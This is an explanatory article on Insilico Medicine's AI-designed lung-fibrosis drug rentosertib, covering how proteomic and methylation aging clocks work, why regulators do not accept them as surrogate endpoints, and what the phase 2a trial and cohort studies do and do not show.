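# Rentosertib's biological-age result and the path to an approved drug for aging

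## What an aging clock measures and what a drug approval requires

In September 2026 Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, published an analysis of blood samples from 42 patients in a trial of rentosertib, its experimental drug for a scarring disease of the lungs. Six "aging clocks", statistical models that estimate from blood proteins how old a body appears, all gave younger ages for patients on the drug than for patients on placebo, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*. That result alone would not get a drug approved for aging. Regulators approve drugs for named diseases and conditions, and none has approved a drug for aging in people. They also want evidence that patients live longer or better, or that a measurement that reliably predicts this has changed. No regulator accepts a clock reading as such a measurement.

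An aging clock estimates biological age, which is how old a body appears from measurements, expressed in years, as opposed to its age by date of birth. How useful the estimate is depends on how the clock works and whose blood was tested.

### The disease and the trial

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) is a progressive, usually fatal scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The body lays down too much extracellular matrix, the scaffolding between cells, and the lungs stiffen and hold less air. IPF mostly affects people over 60 (AJMC, 2025), which is part of why it interests researchers who study aging. Insilico's founder, Zhavoronkov, told referees that median survival is three to four years (peer review file of the September paper, *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial*).

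Doctors track IPF by measuring forced vital capacity (FVC), the volume of air in millilitres that a person can force out after a full breath. FVC falls as the scarring spreads. The drugs nintedanib and pirfenidone, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved for IPF in 2014, slow this decline but don't stop it.

A new drug goes through several phases of testing in people. Phase 1 is a small trial, often in healthy volunteers, to find doses that people tolerate and measure how quickly the body absorbs and clears the drug. Phase 2 enrolls patients. Its early part, phase 2a, mainly assesses safety and dosing, though researchers also look for a first sign of benefit. Phase 3 tests whether the drug works, with far more patients and longer treatment, and usually supplies the main evidence for approval. In the later phases, researchers normally assign patients at random to the drug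 or a placebo, so that the groups differ only by chance and by treatment.

Rentosertib's clock readings come from a 12-week phase 2a trial that enrolled 71 patients and mainly measured safety. The protein analysis included 42 of them. One referee of the September paper objected that this left about ten patients in each group of a trial that Insilico had not designed to test efficacy. The drug entered phase 3 in July 2026. IPF drugs that showed early promise have often failed at that stage. *AI Meets IPF*, a commentary otherwise enthusiastic about rentosertib, acknowledges "multiple late phase trial failures in the last decade".

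### How a clock turns proteins into years

Building a proteomic aging clock, one that works from blood proteins, takes a large store of blood samples from people of known age. Several recent clocks use the UK Biobank, a research project that recruited more than 500,000 people, mostly between 40 and 70, from 2006 to 2010 and has followed their health since. For about 53,000 of them there are measurements of some 2,900 proteins, as Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proteomic aging clock (PAC) predicts age‐related outcomes in middle‐aged and older adults*, describe. In its simplest form the model is a weighted sum:

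predicted age = constant + (weight₁ × protein₁) + (weight₂ × protein₂) + …

Fitting the model means choosing the constant and the weights so that the predicted ages are as close as possible to the real ones, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. With thousands of proteins, a plain fit would also pick up patterns that exist only by chance in that one set of people. Researchers therefore often add a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, which pushes the weights of uninformative proteins to zero. Two common versions are LASSO and the elastic net. *Critical review of aging clocks* describes an early elastic-net clock from 2018 that began with 1,300 proteins in 240 healthy people and used 76 of them.

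Researchers check a finished clock by running it on people who were not in its training data. Argentieri, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Proteomic aging clock predicts mortality and risk of common age-related diseases*, split 45,441 UK Biobank participants into 31,808 for training and 13,633 for testing. They compared six methods and chose gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and so is more flexible than a weighted sum. It came second on the British test set, but they wanted a model that generalized, and it did best on separate samples from China and Finland. Their clock uses 204 proteins. Its predictions correlated with real age at 0.94 in the British test set, 0.92 in China and 0.94 in Finland, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

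A toy version with three proteins shows what happens when such a model is used in a drug trial. Suppose the constant is 40 and the weights are +4 for protein A, +3 for protein B and −2 for protein C. Higher levels of A and B then raise the predicted age, and higher levels of C lower it. The protein levels below are invented group averages, in arbitrary units.

| Group and time | A | B | C | Predicted age |
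|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, at the start | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 40 + 20.0 + 12.0 − 6.0 = 66.0 |
| Drug, week 4 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 40 + 18.0 + 11.4 − 6.2 = 63.2 |
| Placebo, at the start | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 40 + 20.8 + 12.0 − 6.0 = 66.8 |
| Placebo, week 4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 40 + 20.8 + 12.0 − 5.8 = 67.0 |

The drug group's predicted age fell by 2.8 years and the placebo group's rose by 0.2, so relative to their starting points, the drug group was 3.0 years "younger than placebo". Comparing the two groups at week 4 alone would have given 3.8 years, but 0.8 years of that gap existed before treatment. A trial with repeated blood samples can compare treated patients with both the placebo group and their own earlier samples. Zhavoronkov argued to the referees that this makes a better baseline than data from people outside the trial.

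The "years" here measure differences between people. In the training population, people whose predicted ages differed by three years were on average about three years apart in real age, and the drug shifted patients' protein levels by that much. This doesn't show that the patients will live three years longer, or that four weeks of pills reversed three years of damage from aging. Of the 2.8 years in the drug group, 2.0 came from protein A alone (4 × 0.5). Because the formula doesn't account for why a protein changed, a drug that only helped the lungs would produce much the same reading if A is an inflammatory protein that scarred lungs release.

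Clock readings also vary among people of the same age. Argentieri and colleagues define the age gap as predicted age minus real age. Among their participants, the twentieth with the highest gaps averaged 6.3 years and the twentieth with the lowest averaged −6. Their clock explained 88% of the variance in age in a population where age had a standard deviation of 8.2 years, so its typical error for one person at one visit is about 2.8 years. Group averages are steadier, though the averages of two groups of ten such people would still typically differ by about a year by chance. Changes within a person are steadier still, because much of whatever made that person appear older at the start is still present at week 4 and cancels out.

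### Training on age, training on death

The clocks so far are chronological clocks, trained to predict calendar age. A perfect one would return a person's exact age, which is already known, so anything a clock reveals about health has to come from its errors. In the UK Biobank, people whose proteins looked old for their age later had more chronic disease and died at higher rates. But the training doesn't reward the model for predicting disease or death.

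A mortality clock, trained to predict the risk of death, addresses the question more directly. Kuo and colleagues used data from 53,021 UK Biobank participants, 10.9% of whom died over an average of 13.3 years. They fitted a penalized model of time to death, which retained 128 proteins plus calendar age. They then converted risk to years with a Gompertz model, in which the death rate rises by a fixed percentage with each year of age. They fitted this model once with calendar age alone, to get the typical risk at every age, and once with the proteins added, to get each person's risk. A person's proteomic age is, in effect, the age at which the typical risk matches their own. A 60-year-old whose predicted risk of death matches that of an average 66-year-old has a proteomic age of 66.

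This clock tracks calendar age less closely, with a correlation of 0.77, but its years can be interpreted in terms of survival. After adjustment for calendar age, smoking, existing diseases and other factors, each extra year of proteomic age was associated with a death rate about 10% higher. For three extra years, this compounds to a rate about 32% higher.

The two kinds of clock can disagree about who is old for their age. Kuo and colleagues compared their clock with two older measures based on routine blood tests, BioAge (trained on calendar age) and PhenoAge (trained on mortality). After adjustment for calendar age, their clock correlated at 0.37 with PhenoAge and only 0.07 with BioAge. The choice of proteins and laboratory tests will account for some of that difference, but the training target clearly matters. A single team can build both kinds from the same samples, as Goeminne, Vladimirova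 and colleagues (2024) did with UK Biobank proteins. Xiao, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Proteomic aging clocks in epidemiological studies*, add that clocks differ widely in assays, study populations and modeling, which may limit how well they work in new groups.

IPF patients are a new group of this sort. The September analysis included both mortality and chronological clocks, and the mortality clocks put the patients far above their calendar ages before treatment. Zhavoronkov told the referees that this was to be expected in a disease that kills so quickly, and that the chronological clocks stayed closer to real age. The explanation is reasonable, but it also means that a mortality clock partly measures how ill these patients are.

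### Indications, endpoints and surrogates

A drug's indication is the disease or condition for which a regulator approves it, such as high blood pressure or IPF. A geroprotector, a drug that slows or reverses aging processes instead of treating one disease, has no indication of its own.

To get a drug approved for an indication, a company has to show an effect on an endpoint, the outcome that a trial measures to decide whether the drug works. According to the *Glossary* (2016) from the Biomarker Working Group of the FDA and the US National Institutes of Health, an endpoint must be a precisely defined variable, including how and when researchers measure it. For example, "better lungs" is too vague, but "change in FVC, in millilitres, between the first visit and week 52" is precise enough.

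The benefit that ultimately counts is an effect on how a person "feels, functions, or survives". A biomarker is a measured sign of what is going on in the body, such as a protein level or a blood pressure reading. Most people with high blood pressure feel nothing, but they take pills for it because it leads to strokes. A trial that measured strokes would need thousands of patients and several years, whereas blood pressure responds within weeks, so regulators accept a fall in blood pressure in place of a reduction in strokes. A biomarker used this way is called a surrogate endpoint.

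Blood pressure holds that position because of trial results. According to the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *Validated Surrogate Endpoint* (2016), full validation generally requires a clear biological mechanism and, in most cases, several randomized trials in which a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicted its effect on the outcome. A surrogate with a strong rationale but less evidence can count as "reasonably likely" to predict benefit. Such a surrogate can support accelerated approval for a serious disease, though the company has generally had to confirm the benefit in later trials. Candidate surrogates rank below these, and researchers are still evaluating them.

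A biomarker that predicts poor outcomes may not show whether a drug helps patients. After a heart attack, patients with more than ten premature ventricular beats an hour have a markedly higher risk of sudden death. Encainide, flecainide and ethmozine suppressed those beats very well, but in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trials they also markedly increased mortality. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group uses this case to separate the claim that people with a worse reading do worse from the claim that a drug which improves the reading makes people do better. The 10% higher death rate per year of proteomic age is evidence for the first claim. A drug could lower a clock reading by changing proteins that play no part in survival, or cause harm that the clock's proteins do not reflect.

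FVC gained acceptance as a surrogate endpoint less neatly than the definitions suggest. The FDA approved two IPF drugs in 2014 based on changes in FVC. At the time, nobody had established FVC as a surrogate for a meaningful benefit, as FDA reviewers Karimi-Shah and Chowdhury wrote in *Forced vital capacity in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (2015). Reviewing the two applications persuaded the agency to accept lung function as a stand-in for mortality, according to Pink Sheet's *Esbriet, Ofev Reviews Convinced FDA Of Acceptable IPF Endpoint*. The FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* now has a row for FVC in pulmonary fibrosis, as it does for blood pressure in hypertension. The adult tables have no row for aging or for an aging clock.

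FVC had an advantage over aging clocks because it measures the failing organ, and the FDA-NIH group allows that a biomarker directly in the path of a disease may sometimes qualify without extensive trial evidence. A clock gives weight to a protein because its level tracks age or death, whether or not the protein contributes to either. For now, a clock is at best a candidate surrogate. If rentosertib's phase 3 trial shows a convincing effect on FVC, Insilico could seek approval for IPF, but even younger readings on all six clocks would not add aging to the label.

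## 2019 to 2025: a lung drug chosen with aging in mind

Insilico was working on aging long before it used aging clocks on patients' blood, and it presents rentosertib as a product of that work. In 2019 the company began looking for a new way to treat fibrosis with PandaOmics, its software for ranking genes as possible drug targets. The top-ranked gene encodes TNIK (TRAF2- and NCK-interacting kinase), the enzyme that rentosertib blocks. Kinases switch other proteins on or off by attaching phosphate groups to them, and TNIK takes part in several signaling pathways that drive scarring. Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years, but it was a new target for IPF.

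### How TNIK came top

PandaOmics combined molecular data from the tissue of IPF patients, such as which genes were unusually active, with maps of protein interactions and text from papers, grant applications and trial records. Each scoring method ranked the genes, and the software merged the rankings. Insilico also filtered for kinases that a small molecule could plausibly block and that few others had pursued for fibrosis. TNIK ranked first of the five leading candidates, though different filters could have put another gene first.

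To check the method, Insilico trained PandaOmics on data published before a cut-off date and tested whether it identified the targets that drug companies later pursued. This is a fair test of whether the software can predict which targets companies will choose, but it is weaker evidence that those targets lead to working drugs, since many of the targets companies pursue do not.

It is less clear how much aging influenced the choice. The ranking that put TNIK first used fibrosis data, and a separate analysis supplied the link to aging. Pun, Leung and colleagues (2022) published that analysis in March 2022, in *Hallmarks of aging-based dual-purpose disease and age-associated targets predicted using PandaOmics*, and they mention that the software had already nominated targets for IPF and kidney fibrosis. *AI Meets IPF*, by Insilico's own scientists, however, describes TNIK as the result of combining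 aging targets, fibrosis targets and aging clocks. By July 2026, when it announced the phase 3 trial, Insilico Medicine (2026) was calling its whole platform "aging-biology-driven".

The team was looking for genes connected to the "hallmarks of aging", a widely used list of processes that contribute to aging, including DNA damage and the exhaustion of stem cells. PandaOmics ranked targets for 14 age-associated diseases, including IPF, and for 19 other diseases. The team took the top 100 genes for the age-associated group at each of three levels of novelty, then searched the literature for links between those 300 genes and the hallmarks. They found links for 145, including TNIK, which they listed under stiffening of the extracellular matrix. TNIK was not on their final list of nine targets for treating both aging and disease.

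Pun and colleagues added matrix stiffening, along with some other processes, to the nine hallmarks on the original 2013 list. Matrix stiffening is close to a description of fibrosis, so TNIK's place among the 145 partly reflects the enzyme's role in scarring. Insilico wanted targets that would serve both purposes, but its evidence on TNIK was mainly about fibrosis.

### Designing and testing the molecule

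Insilico designed the drug itself with another system, Chemistry42, which generates molecular structures. The company started from published crystal structures of TNIK. Kinases take their phosphate from ATP, the cell's fuel molecule, so a drug that occupies the pocket where ATP binds stops the enzyme from working. Insilico chose that pocket and required each candidate to form a hydrogen bond at a particular point in it and to carry a water-repelling group that would reach into a cavity behind the pocket. Such cavities vary more from kinase to kinase than the pocket does, so a molecule that fills one is less likely to block the wrong enzyme. Thirty generative models then proposed structures in parallel and shared their scores, so each could build on the others' better proposals.

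Chemists made the most promising compounds and tested them against TNIK. The early ones blocked the enzyme at very low concentrations but would have made poor drugs, because liver preparations broke them down quickly, they interfered with liver enzymes that clear other medicines, and they barely dissolved. Further rounds of design and testing led to rentosertib, which appears in earlier papers as INS018_055 or ISM001-055. Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to naming a candidate drug. *AI Meets IPF* gives an industry average of two and a half to four years from the start of a project to a candidate.

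In the laboratory, rentosertib halved TNIK's activity at 31 nanomoles per litre, and TNIK was the most sensitive of the kinases tested. The drug also inhibited several others at higher but still fairly low concentrations, including a receptor for TGF-β, a signaling protein that is one of the main drivers of scarring. Rentosertib therefore probably does more than block TNIK. Silencing the TNIK gene in lung cells produced changes similar to the drug's, which suggests that TNIK accounts for a good part of the effect.

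The drug also reduced scarring in animals. Researchers injured the lungs of mice with bleomycin, a chemical that causes scarring, and treated the mice for two weeks. The lowest dose reduced the scarred area by more than 50% compared with untreated mice, and the two higher doses reduced it by more than 75%. Rentosertib was also effective in animal models of kidney and skin fibrosis. In phase 1 trials in New Zealand and China, healthy volunteers tolerated the drug well for up to a week, and it did not build up in the blood.

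AI ranked the targets and proposed the structures, while people set the filters and chose the pocket. All the evidence that the molecule has any effect came from ordinary experiments on enzymes, cells, animals and patients.

### The senescence experiments

The most direct evidence on aging from this period comes from cells grown in dishes. Senescent cells have permanently stopped dividing but remain alive, and many secrete inflammatory signals that affect the surrounding tissue. They accumulate with age and in the lungs of IPF patients. Experimental drugs called senolytics kill these cells, while others called senomorphics leave them alive and suppress what they secrete.

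Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Driven Robotics Laboratory Identifies Pharmacological TNIK Inhibition as a Potent Senomorphic Agent*, tested rentosertib on human fibroblasts, the cells that produce extracellular matrix. They used two lines of lung fibroblasts and skin fibroblasts from healthy donors. In one set of experiments, they made the cells senescent with two hours of doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug, then gave them rentosertib for 72 hours at concentrations up to 10 micromoles per litre (µM). In another, they grew lung fibroblasts for eight weeks, until the cells naturally stopped dividing, and kept some in 0.3, 1 or 3 µM rentosertib from an early stage.

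The main test was a stain for SA-β-gal, an enzyme activity typical of senescent cells. In the doxorubicin experiments, fewer cells stained positive as the dose of rentosertib rose, and the total number of cells hardly changed, so the drug was not simply killing the senescent ones. The effect was about as large as that of rapamycin, a transplant drug that extends life in mice. At 1 µM, rentosertib also lowered the activity of the genes for TGF-β and several inflammatory signals, including IL-6 and IL-8. Silencing the TNIK gene also reduced the staining.

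In the eight-week experiment, however, the genes p16 and p21, which keep senescent cells from dividing, were as active with the drug as without it, and treated cells divided no more times than untreated ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that long-term treatment "prevents replicative senescence", but their data better fit the narrower claim that the cells still stopped dividing and were less inflammatory afterwards. Most of the staining comparisons also rest on three to six wells of cells per group.

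The treated cells also made less TGF-β and less fibronectin, a component of scar tissue, but an effective fibrosis drug would probably have that effect whether or not it affects aging elsewhere in the body.

Tang and colleagues, nearly all of whom work for Insilico, write that the drug still needs tests in living organisms and validated biomarkers before it could be used as an anti-aging therapy. The company sounded more confident six months later, when Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Age-related diseases as a testbed for anti-aging therapeutics* that falls in inflammatory and fibrotic markers had "validated" rentosertib's anti-aging properties. They cited the same cell study.

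### The phase 2a trial

Rentosertib's first trial in patients, GENESIS-IPF, ran at 22 sites in China from June 2023 to August 2024. It was double-blind, so neither patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what. For 12 weeks, 18 patients took 30 mg once daily, 18 took 30 mg twice daily, 18 took 60 mg once daily and 17 took a placebo. About half of the 71 patients also stayed on nintedanib or pirfenidone.

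The primary endpoint was safety. Adverse events were about equally common in all four groups, few were serious, and they went away when patients stopped the drug. Liver toxicity and diarrhea were the main reasons for stopping early. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* also lists low potassium among the rarer problems.

Nintedanib complicates the liver findings, because it can itself raise liver enzymes and cause diarrhea. According to Drug Discovery News, side effects were most frequent in patients taking both drugs. The trial was too small to tell whether rentosertib added to nintedanib's effects or nintedanib caused many of the side effects by itself. The answer matters for IPF, where many patients will want to take a new drug on top of an old one. It would matter more for aging, because a healthy 65-year-old who might take a pill for decades has much less reason to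 accept a risk of reversible liver damage than someone with a disease that kills within a few years.

The trial could also have missed rare or delayed harms. Only 54 patients took rentosertib, so a side effect that occurred in none of them could still have a true rate as high as 5 or 6%. The trial also lasted only 12 weeks, too short to detect harms that take a year to appear.

The trial became famous for its result on lung function, a secondary endpoint. FVC rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) on 60 mg once daily and fell by 20.3 ml (−116.1 to 75.6) on placebo. A confidence interval is the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for 60 mg once daily lies above zero, which is unusual in IPF. *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* notes that even the newest approved drug,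 nerandomilast, only slows the disease.

The test of a drug, however, is the difference between the groups, which here is 118.7 ml. The two groups' intervals extend 87.5 ml and 95.9 ml on either side of their averages. For independent groups, these combine to √(87.5² + 95.9²), or about 130 ml, so the true difference could be anywhere from about −11 ml to +249 ml. That range includes a large benefit and, just barely, no benefit. This is a rough calculation, and an analysis that adjusts for patients' starting values could give a narrower range.

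A single patient could shift these averages. In two patients, one on placebo and one on 30 mg once daily, FVC readings changed by more than 600 ml between screening and the start of treatment, so their true starting points were uncertain. A 600 ml error in one of 17 patients shifts the group's average by 35 ml, more than the average decline on placebo. The investigators also analyzed the results without these two patients.

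When the first results came out, GEN reported that Insilico described the FVC improvement as dose-dependent, with gains at every dose and the largest on 60 mg once daily. GEN also reported that cough scores improved on 60 mg once daily but not meaningfully on either 30 mg regimen. Yet patients on 30 mg twice daily took the same total daily dose as those on 60 mg once daily. If only the single larger dose works, the peak level in the blood must matter more than the daily total. That is possible, but with 18 patients per group, the difference in cough scores could easily be chance. AJMC quoted the investigators as calling the broader quality-of-life data "largely inconclusive".

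Blood proteins gave the FVC result some support. COL1A1, a collagen protein that is often elevated in fibrosis, fell in all three rentosertib groups, most on 60 mg once daily. Patients whose COL1A1 fell further tended to gain more FVC. The anti-inflammatory protein IL-10 rose on 60 mg, and that change also correlated with FVC. These results would be expected if the drug were reducing scarring, though these measurements were an exploratory endpoint.

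Twelve weeks is also a short trial for IPF. Zhavoronkov and colleagues cite annual FVC losses of 130 to 210 ml in untreated patients, which comes to 30 to 48 ml in 12 weeks. Less inflammation could produce a one-time gain, after which the decline might resume at its old pace. Longer follow-up would show whether this happens, and the investigators asked for longer and larger trials with patients from around the world. A parallel phase 2a trial in the United States, designed for 60 adults, was still enrolling when the Chinese results came out.

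Insilico Medicine called the June 2025 publication the industry's "first proof-of-concept clinical validation of AI-driven drug discovery". The trial's results were a good reason to test the drug in more patients, but it was still unclear whether rentosertib works in IPF.

### IPF as a test bed for aging drugs

Two months after the trial results appeared, Zhavoronkov and colleagues argued that a company interested in aging should begin with IPF. Three of the four authors work for Insilico. Their reasons are partly commercial. Aging is not an indication, so a company needs a disease to earn money from, and a phase 3 trial costs $100 million to $300 million or more. If a drug acts on processes that many diseases share, success in IPF could lead to its use in others, such as liver cirrhosis, chronic kidney disease and atherosclerosis. They also hope success would attract investment and speed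 up legislation on trials of aging drugs. IPF suits this plan because it progresses quickly and has well-defined endpoints, so a company finds out sooner whether its drug works.

Evidence supports the biological part of the argument. Between 10 and 20% of patients with familial IPF carry mutations in genes that maintain telomeres, the protective chromosome ends that shorten with age. Senescent cells seem to help drive the disease. Lung tissue from IPF patients also appeared older than healthy tissue on four clocks that estimate age from chemical marks on DNA.

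Zhavoronkov and colleagues tried to put a number on the overlap. For each of 13 diseases they collected genes with strong published evidence as drug targets, and repeatedly drew 50 from the top 60. They then checked which biological pathways these genes belonged to more often than chance would predict. AI agents with access to GPT-4 had assigned each pathway to one or more of 11 hallmarks. The hallmark scores add up to a total, which the authors multiply by a diversity factor:

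diversity factor = (hallmarks with a score above zero ÷ 11) × (1 + evenness)

Evenness runs from 0, when one hallmark dominates completely, to 1, when all contribute equally. A disease that involves all 11 hallmarks equally gets a factor of 2, while one with the same total from a single hallmark gets 1/11, or about 0.09, so its final score is 22 times lower.

IPF scored above 60 out of 100, as did type 2 diabetes, Parkinson's disease and rheumatoid arthritis. The abstract calls IPF the disease "most aligned with aging". The main text makes the weaker claim that IPF was one of several top scorers and was preferable because of its speed and clear endpoints.

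The ranking depends heavily on choices that could have been made differently. The authors say they chose some weights arbitrarily and that understudied hallmarks may score too low. The diversity factor is designed to reward breadth, which favors diseases that researchers have already studied from many angles. Because the inputs are drug targets, the score partly measures what scientists have chosen to study. The ranking is a reasonable way to generate ideas, but a high score is poor evidence that treating the disease treats aging.

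The larger problem is that a drug's helping IPF patients doesn't show that it slows aging. Zhavoronkov and colleagues may be right that a sufficiently powerful aging drug would probably help IPF patients, but the reverse doesn't follow. Nintedanib and pirfenidone both slow the loss of FVC, and nobody takes that as proof that they are geroprotectors. Zhavoronkov and colleagues call success against an age-related disease a "necessary criterion" for a geroprotector, which leaves open what would be sufficient. Their survey of the field also notes that danazol, a hormone drug that lengthens telomeres, had no effect on FVC in observational studies of patients.

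Lung function shows how hard it is to separate the two effects. Scarring had caused most of the patients' loss of lung volume, so a drug that reversed a little of it would produce the same 98 ml gain in FVC without affecting normal aging. The gain therefore doesn't show that the drug undid three to eight years of lung aging, even though the same paper gives the normal decline in older adults as 13 to 34 ml a year. The trial also couldn't have detected an effect on normal aging by itself, because normal aging lowers FVC by only 3 to 8 ml in 12 weeks and the uncertainty in the comparison with placebo was about 130 ml either way.

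The overlap between IPF and aging makes it more plausible that one drug could act on both, but when a treated patient improves, an effect on either could usually explain it. All 71 people in the trial had IPF, so there was no group in which rentosertib could have affected aging without also treating the disease. Zhavoronkov and colleagues recommended that companies add aging clocks to their trials to detect wider effects, and called clocks "a perfect tool" for the purpose. But clock results are harder to interpret in IPF, because the disease itself can make tissue appear older.

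## Up to August 2026: what aging clocks had shown in populations and in trials

When Zhavoronkov and colleagues urged companies to add aging clocks to their trials, the case for proteomic clocks rested almost entirely on cohort studies, in which researchers usually measure people's blood once and then track who falls ill or dies. By August 2026, such studies covered tens of thousands of people, and their results agreed fairly well. Trials had produced much less evidence, most of it from clocks that use DNA instead of proteins.

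### Predicting death and disease

Argentieri and colleagues followed their 45,441 UK Biobank participants for 11 to 16 years, during which 4,828 died. They estimated that the 5% of participants with the highest age gaps (predicted age minus real age) had 3.6 times the risk of death of the 5% with the lowest. The ratio was 5.8 for Alzheimer's disease and 3.1 for chronic kidney disease. The two groups' average age gaps differed by 12.3 years, so the ratio for death works out to about 11% more risk per year of age gap (1.11^12.3 ≈ 3.6).

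An undiagnosed illness could both raise a clock reading and later kill the patient, so the clock might only be detecting disease early. Argentieri and colleagues checked for this by separately analyzing 20,315 participants who had never been diagnosed with any of the study's 26 diseases. Even in this group, people with higher age gaps had a weaker grip, slower reactions and poorer lung function. The link with mortality also held among people who had never smoked.

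The association has been found in more than one cohort and with more than one laboratory method. In *Associations of proteomic age clocks with lifestyle risk factors, incident chronic diseases*, Robinson, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied five clocks built by other teams to 17,473 people from five European countries, followed for up to 28 years. The clocks used SomaScan, a different protein test from the one in the UK Biobank. All five predicted death, and their average predicted it best. Each extra year of age gap on this averaged clock was associated with a 13% higher risk of death, which they convert to about six months of life lost. They repeated the mortality analysis in Whitehall II, a study of British civil servants in which 1,643 of 6,240 participants had died. All the clocks predicted death there too, though somewhat less strongly.

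Three teams using different proteins and training targets found 10 to 13% per year, which is good evidence that blood proteins carry information about survival. The range was wider for single clocks, and the figure for the weakest of the five in the European study was only 5%.

Robinson and colleagues found that the combined clock only slightly improved predictions of death based on what a doctor already knows. They used the concordance index, which is roughly how often a model gives the higher risk to whichever of two people dies first. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Age and sex alone scored 0.71. Adding the clock raised this to 0.73, as did adding smoking, alcohol, weight, diet, exercise and education instead. Adding both gave 0.74. Most of the predictive power came from age and sex, but a blood test that matches a lifestyle questionnaire is still useful, particularly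 if people misreport how much they drink.

The clocks also often gave different results for the same person. In the European data, the age gaps from any two of the five clocks correlated at between 0.35 and 0.63, so a person who was old for their age on one clock could easily be average on another. Only nine proteins appeared in all five clocks, but all five relied heavily on proteins of the extracellular matrix and on inflammatory signals. Argentieri and colleagues found much the same when they reduced their clock to the 20 most informative proteins, which include elastin and a collagen, both of which a fibrosis drug might well change.

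More recent clocks estimate the age of individual organs from proteins that come mainly from one organ. Researchers hope to learn which part of a person is aging fastest. *Organ-specific proteomic aging clocks predict disease and longevity across diverse populations* (2025) describes ten organ clocks, developed in 43,616 UK Biobank participants and checked in China and the United States. In about 4,000 Chinese participants, each extra year on a kidney clock was associated with a 19% higher risk of chronic kidney disease but only a 3% higher risk of stroke, according to *Proteomic organ-specific signatures, ageing traits, disease risks and genetic architecture* (2026). Another team built clocks for more than 40 cell types. *Translating cellular aging clocks into disease risk prediction* (2026), a commentary on that work, says the clocks predicted neurodegenerative disease, cancer and death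 up to 15 years before clinical onset.

The brain results are harder to reconcile. In the UK Biobank, brain aging had the strongest link with mortality of any organ. In the European cohort, a brain clock built by a different team predicted none of the neurodegenerative diseases that Robinson and colleagues studied. The choice of proteins or the people in the training data may explain this. Wen (2025), who built 11 organ clocks, warns that illness among the people in the training data can affect how well a clock works elsewhere and how to interpret it.

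In a May 2026 *Nature Aging* review, Xiao and colleagues suggest that proteomic clocks may also be useful as response biomarkers, meaning measurements that change when a treatment takes effect. Cohort studies don't test treatments, so they can't establish whether clocks work well for this purpose.

### Sixteen clocks in 51 studies

Most of what researchers knew in August 2026 about aging clocks and treatment came from methylation clocks. These estimate age from methyl groups, chemical tags that attach to DNA at many sites and help control which genes are active. The pattern of tags changes with age, and a laboratory can measure it from an ordinary blood sample. Because trial teams had often stored their methylation data, researchers could apply new clocks to old trials.

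Sehgal, Borrus and colleagues (2026), in *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, calculated the same 16 clocks for 51 studies of proposed longevity treatments, including drugs, diets, supplements and organ transplants. The studies had 3,128 blood samples in total. Earlier papers had each reported a different selection of clocks, which made them hard to compare and made it easy to publish only the clocks with favorable results. Sehgal and colleagues removed the part of each reading that calendar age explained, divided the rest by the clock's normal spread in a large US population, and tested whether people's readings changed between the samples taken before and after treatment.

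Across the 16 clocks together, 19 treatments lowered biological age and five raised it. After correction for the number of tests, those counts fell to 13 and three. About half of the treatments had no significant effect. The average change was −0.06 standard deviations, or about a third of a year, since one standard deviation is four to six years on most clocks that give a result in years. Drugs lowered biological age more than diet and exercise did, with an average change of −0.09 standard deviations against −0.04. Supplements and medical procedures had no significant effect as groups.

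The clocks responded differently, which matters when choosing one for a trial. The oldest clocks, trained to predict calendar age, rose in some studies and fell in others with no clear pattern. Clocks trained on mortality, or on how fast people's health declines, responded more often and were more consistent with each other. DunedinPACE, which estimates the pace of aging rather than an age, fell in 16 studies and rose in one, and was most sensitive to lifestyle changes. GrimAge version 2, a mortality clock, was most sensitive to drugs and fell in eight of the 14 drug studies.

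Sehgal and colleagues proposed two checks for telling a real effect from a chance one. Clocks of the same type should move together within a study, and the treatment should move the same clocks in a second study. Few treatments passed both checks.

| Treatment | Change on the newer methylation clocks |
|---|---|
| Anti-TNF drugs, which block an inflammatory signal, in arthritis and bowel disease | Nearly all fell by similar amounts, in more than one study |
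| Two versions of the Mediterranean diet, in healthy people | Similar groups of clocks fell in both |
| Metformin, a diabetes drug | Three of the more reliable clocks fell |
| Senolytics, in five studies | Clocks moved in different directions, within and between studies |
| Quitting smoking | One of the more reliable clocks fell |
| Gastric bypass surgery | None of the more reliable clocks fell |

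General aging clocks barely changed after people quit smoking or had bypass surgery (the last two rows), even though quitting is one of the surest ways to live longer and the surgery has large benefits for people with severe obesity. Scores for single body systems were more responsive, with the lung score falling after people quit smoking and the metabolic score falling after surgery. Sehgal and colleagues suggest that a general clock averages out such effects. If so, an unchanged reading on a general clock is weak evidence that a treatment does nothing, and the case for using general clocks to rank treatments is weaker.

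Clock readings fell much further in sick people than in healthy ones. PCGrimAge, a version of GrimAge reworked to reduce measurement noise, fell by an average of 0.22 standard deviations in the ten studies of patients with a disease and 0.04 in the 41 studies of healthy people. In the healthy groups, no clock's average fall survived correction for multiple testing. Sehgal and colleagues offer two plausible explanations: sick people have more room to improve, and some clocks were trained on older or sicker populations and so pick up changes in illness best. But the same result would appear if the clocks were partly measuring the disease and the treatments were working against it. For example, anti-TNF drugs suppress inflammation, and GrimAge version 2 incorporates an estimate of C-reactive protein, a standard marker of inflammation, so its reading would fall even if the drugs did nothing to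 aging. Sehgal and colleagues list this problem among their study's limitations.

The analysis also has a design weakness, because its main test compared people with their own earlier samples rather than with a control group. Patients often enter a study when they are at their worst and then improve somewhat on their own, which could lower a reading even if the treatment did nothing. Four control datasets showed no significant change overall, which is reassuring, but four is few compared with 51. Several authors work for TruDiagnostic, a company that sells methylation tests and supplied some of the data.

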